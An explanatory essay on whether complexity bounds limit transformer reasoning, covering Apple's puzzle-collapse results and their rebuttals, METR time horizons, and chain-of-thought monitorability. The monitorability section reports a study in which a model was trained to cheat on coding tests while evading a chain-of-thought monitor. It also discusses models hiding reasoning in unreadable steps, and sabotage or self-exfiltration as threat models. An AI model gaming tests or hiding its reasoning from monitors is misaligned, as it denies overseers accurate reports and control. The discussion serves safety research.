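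Liu and colleagues also make a prediction about diffusion models, which produce an output by refining all of it over many sampling steps. They prove that if the network used in each step is in TC0, the whole model stays in TC0 however many steps it takes. They therefore expect extra steps to stop helping on serial problems, and they recommend processors with low latency as well as highly parallel ones. These claims are more specific than the general hypothesis and easier to test.

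### Apple's puzzles

The best-known claim of a ceiling on reasoning rests on experiments rather than a theorem. In the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek on four puzzles that can be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

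In every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. In a river-crossing puzzle, models mostly failed with three pairs of people, a case that takes only 11 crossings to solve. Near the collapse, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had tokens left, and putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

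The TC0 bound does not predict this collapse. A short formula gives the disk and both pegs for the k-th move of the Tower of Hanoi from the binary digits of k, so a shallow circuit can find any move without working out the earlier ones. Sikka and Sikka cite the puzzle as one that inherently needs exponential time, but it takes that long only because the list of moves is exponentially long.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the river crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the test penalized models for not solving impossible puzzles. Lawsen also estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a 64,000-token limit runs out at 12 or 13 disks. Several models handled 15 disks with very high accuracy when asked for a program that prints the moves, though Lawsen ran too few trials for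 firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible river crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that output limits could not explain the remaining failures, since with about ten disks the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 of roughly 1,000 moves. This is a good answer to Lawsen's suggestion that models were cutting their solutions short, because stopping early would omit moves rather than produce illegal ones. The collapse was real for these models, but its cause remained unresolved.

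*A model of errors in transformers* later tested models on the first moves for ten disks, with the labels shuffled so that models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed again, and the shape of the decline matched an accumulation of small random errors better than a breakdown of reasoning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the tests to nine families of puzzles and newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, and still reports a sharp collapse.

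If small errors are the cause, catching them should remove the barrier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a complete solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system split the task into single moves and used voting to choose each one. If errors are independent and one move in 1,000 is wrong on average, the chance of a perfect solution without voting is about 1 in 10^456. A majority vote among three attempts at each move would leave about three errors in the whole solution, and a vote among five would give a 99 per cent chance of none.

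This result used an unchanged transformer architecture, so the collapse Apple reported was a limit on how long those models could work alone in one context without an uncorrected mistake, not a limit of the architecture.

### The record by December 2026

The 27-hour time horizon mentioned earlier comes from METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The best public models reached it on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. The tasks mostly involve software, which we would expect to be difficult based on the theory of state tracking.

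AI also solved major open problems outside complexity theory. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

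These results contradict the inference that a bound on a single forward pass implies a low limit on useful work. They are consistent with the bound itself, because agents write long chains of thought and run programs.

The record is more consistent with worries about reliability. METR's headline time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If failures occurred at a constant rate over the length of a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 23 minutes. The pessimists' case is therefore stronger for work where a single mistake is costly and nobody can check the result.

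| Forecast | Basis | Assumption behind the forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal: parallelism may be a weakness of scaling | TC0 bound | Models answer in one pass | Too vague to score; written steps avoid the limit |
| Dziri and colleagues: writing out steps will not solve the problem | Accumulating errors | Models recover from errors only by luck | Mostly wrong, but right about problems larger than the training examples |
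| Peng and colleagues: transformers cannot reliably combine facts | Bound for one layer | Deeper models share the weakness | Wrong for the best current models at the sizes tested |
| Sikka and Sikka: agents cannot do or check complex tasks | Operations in one pass | An answer takes one pass | Wrong as a general claim |
| Liu and colleagues: progress needs more sequential steps | TC0 bound and an unproved separation inside P | The important tasks are serial | Right so far, though mostly known in advance |
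| Shojaee and colleagues: reasoning models may face a fundamental barrier | Experiments | The failures are not just uncorrected slips | The collapse recurred, but splitting and voting got past it |

### Whether hard tasks require readable reasoning

The same limit on depth also supports a hopeful forecast. If a model cannot do long sequential work inside one pass, it has to write some of that work down, and people or other programs can read it for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) claims that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand it by default. The paper was written jointly by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere.

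Only the first claim comes from the theory. A proof about depth shows that information must pass through the tokens, but the tokens need not mean what they appear to mean. For the second claim, Korbak and colleagues rely on the habits a model picks up from human writing. They also distinguish tasks that require a model to write out its reasoning from tasks where it only tends to, because a model can more easily hide reasoning that it doesn't have to write out.

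Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned the first claim into a formula. For a transformer with L layers, vectors of length D and a context of T tokens, the longest computation between two readable tokens grows like L(log T + log D). Feeding back hidden vectors in place of words multiplies that length by the number of such steps, so the bound of 11,662 operations for Gemma 3 27B would rise to about 11.7 million after 1,000 unreadable steps. A memory of unreadable vectors that persists between conversations would remove the bound.

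There is good evidence that current models need their chains of thought for hard problems. When He and colleagues erased the chains, models did much worse on competition mathematics. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work by Emmons and colleagues, which found that the chain became a necessary part of the computation once tasks were difficult enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that in stress tests on such tasks, models struggled to evade a monitor and still do the task well.

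But the threshold for "sufficiently difficult" is rising. Korbak and colleagues warned that fewer tasks would qualify as models learned to do more complex reasoning internally, and GPT-6 Astra's jump in single-pass time horizon, to an estimated 15 to 40 minutes, supports this. The forecast still holds for the longest tasks but is now weaker for those of intermediate length. To be useful for safety, it needs a numerical threshold, because a model may already be able to work out a plan that would take a person 20 minutes in a single pass that nobody can read.

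Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a task, a monitor may miss what matters. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a small model to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. The monitor then caught only 1.4 per cent of the solutions that cheated. Further training, which rewarded chains for carrying information about the output, raised this to 37.4 per cent, with few false alarms. In a second experiment, training a larger model to write shorter chains lowered their score for completeness and clarity from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, and the same reward recovered more than half of the loss. Readability therefore depends heavily on what developers reward, and expressivity bounds do not guarantee it.

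Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning. They think it is probably needed for acts such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of a company's control, which involve planning and avoiding detection. The argument would not cover a harmful act that takes little planning, even if the theory applied perfectly.

### Explanation or prediction

Defenders of the bounds can point out that the theory allows for these successes. A single pass through a transformer has limited depth, but writing out intermediate steps adds more. The major advances in reasoning came when developers trained models to write more steps and gave them tools. On this view, the theorems are correct, but people applied them to systems they don't cover.

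Critics can reply that this account could explain any result. If a model fails, the bound explains the failure, as theorists said of multiplication, and if it succeeds, it must have used a chain of thought. Such an account doesn't predict either outcome, and it deserves little credit if it was developed only after reasoning models had succeeded. The dates allow a partial test of whether it was.

| Date | Event |
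|---|---|
| November 2021 to January 2022 | Google researchers show that writing out intermediate steps improves models' answers |
| 2022 | Merrill and Sabharwal prove the TC0 bound and exclude models that read their own output |
| May 2023 | Feng and colleagues prove that written steps let transformers solve problems beyond the bound; *Faith and Fate* appears |
| October 2023 | Merrill and Sabharwal relate the number of steps to computing power |
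| February 2024 | Li and colleagues prove related results for constant precision; Peng and colleagues publish their limits |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview, its first reasoning model |
| July 2025 | Sikka and Sikka, Liu and colleagues, and Korbak and colleagues publish their forecasts |

The theorems about chains of thought came 7 to 16 months before the first reasoning model, so theorists did not devise them to explain its success. A reader of the May 2023 proof could have correctly predicted that longer chains of thought would extend what models can do.

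The critics are also right that engineers had been prompting models to write out their steps for more than a year before Feng and colleagues explained why it could help. And they are right that the theorems left open the questions on which forecasts differed: whether training would produce reliable chains of steps, how soon, and for which tasks.

The dates also count against some of the pessimists. When Sikka and Sikka wrote that reasoning models would probably not escape the limit, the relevant theorems were more than a year old and o1-preview had been available for ten months. *Faith and Fate* dismissed written steps, but it can hardly be faulted for missing Feng and colleagues' proof of how much those steps could add, which came out the same month.
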